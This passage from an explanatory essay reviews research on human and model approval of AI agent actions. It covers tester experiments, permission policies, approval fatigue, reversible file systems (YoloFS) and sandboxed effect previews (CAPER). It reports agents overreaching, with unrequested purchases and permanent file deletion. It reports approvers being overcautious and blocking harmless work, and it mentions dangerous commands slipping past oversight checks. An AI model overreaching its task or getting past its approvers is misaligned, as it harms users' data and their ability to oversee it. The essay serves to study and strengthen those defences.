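Anthropic tested human attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. They refused the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

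Approval by habit probably explains some of this very large gap. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue can't be the main reason, since they missed about 83 per cent even near the start. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong approval. People with their own files at risk might be more careful.

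The experiment also didn't test the main advantage of a human approver, which is knowing what the request was meant to cover. A user who says "clean up the PR" knows whether that includes overwriting the shared history, but the testers only had to notice that a command was dangerous. Auto mode is already good at noticing danger, and its typical mistake is misjudging what the user consented to. The comparison counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or auto mode would have stopped harmless work.

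Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the commands through. He would like more independent checks of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer who uses manual approval for live infrastructure.

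People might do better if they set their own rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

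One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote a policy in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

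| Yan's results | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Policy set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote a policy blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing a policy didn't reliably save time either, once Yan included setup time.

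Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan can't say why they approved so many. "Ask" was perhaps reasonable for spending or deletion, where "never" would have blocked some necessary actions. No task needed private information, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it.

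Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't need it, and a traveller might still be glad of an airport lounge. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that Yan matched to something they had earlier said they "never" wanted. The day was a simulation, so a mistaken approval had no real consequences. Yan also recruited some of the policy group later than the others, but the result was similar without those later participants.

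An agent that learns from approvals could make the problem worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a related pattern in reviews of agent-written code, where approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. Growing trust may explain part of that decline.

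How an agent asks probably matters too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. The charity manager would learn little from a line of code that deletes a folder. A prompt such as "This will delete Priya's grant drafts. Has she agreed?" would point out the relevant fact, but the agent has to recognise that fact before it can ask.

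### Making changes reversible

If a user can undo a deletion, the agent doesn't need to be as certain before acting. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a permanent mistake and 1 for a recoverable one, permanently deleting a file that has a 95 per cent chance of being clutter is worth −4.05. Moving it to a holding folder is worth 0.90, slightly more than the 0.85 for asking.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built this kind of protection into a file system called YoloFS. They had first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the harmful cases where it was known whether the data could be recovered, 40 per cent involved permanent loss. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files changed after each command and lets it return to an earlier state.

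They tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For example, one command meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Claude Code detected the damage and reversed it in eight projects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. Claude Code detected the deletion but treated it as normal.

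The real files were still intact in all 11 cases, so a user could have rejected the changes. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice the problem during review. A review at the end could become as habitual as any other approval, though it involves fewer decisions and shows which files would change. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about as often.

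### Showing an approver what happened

The effects of a command often depend on where the agent runs it. A project's "clean" command might delete only temporary files in one folder but the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore run each command in an isolated environment before anyone approves it. Their system, CAPER, records which files changed, what the command printed and whether it tried to use the network. A separate model compares this record with the user's task and either keeps the changes or restores the previous state.

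The test used 102 tasks built so that an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool with hidden destructive behaviour. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, so an approver that judged only the wording couldn't tell the two apart.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
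| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approver, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins. From predictions, it could apparently tell that a command might be dangerous but not whether it was. When given the observed effects, it could allow harmless work.

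A separate approver also seems to help. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on the same dangerous tasks and left the agent to judge its own changes, 35.3 per cent ended in harm. In 36 runs the agent reversed nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. A final review by the user might have prevented some of that damage, but the test didn't include one.

On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, some involving planted instructions, CAPER cut harmful outcomes from 19.7 to 6.7 per cent, while the next best system cut them to 14.8 per cent. But the agent safely completed only 48.6 per cent of the tasks, down from 57.4 per cent with no approver, because it more often declined or stopped to ask. The approver also took about three seconds per command.

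A report of effects can't supply a limit that the user never stated. It would show that Priya's folder was about to disappear, but not whether Priya had agreed. For .env.old, the approver would also have to find out that no other copy existed. The report makes it less likely that someone will misjudge how much an action affects, but it doesn't establish what the manager wanted.

Restoring the old state isn't always possible, either. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a complete undo. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the person must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. *AgentRewind* (2026), another system for reversing an agent's work, can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the charity's blank report has already gone to a funder, moving the budget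 back will fix only the next report.

An undo can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that somebody else had made since. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision. Sorting actions by reversibility also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. Across 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that distinguished reading from writing.

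A holding folder only postpones the decision about what to delete. If the manager wants the drive to be easier to use, moving the clutter out of sight may be enough. But if the drive is full, the moved files still take up the same space, and somebody has to decide which ones to delete.
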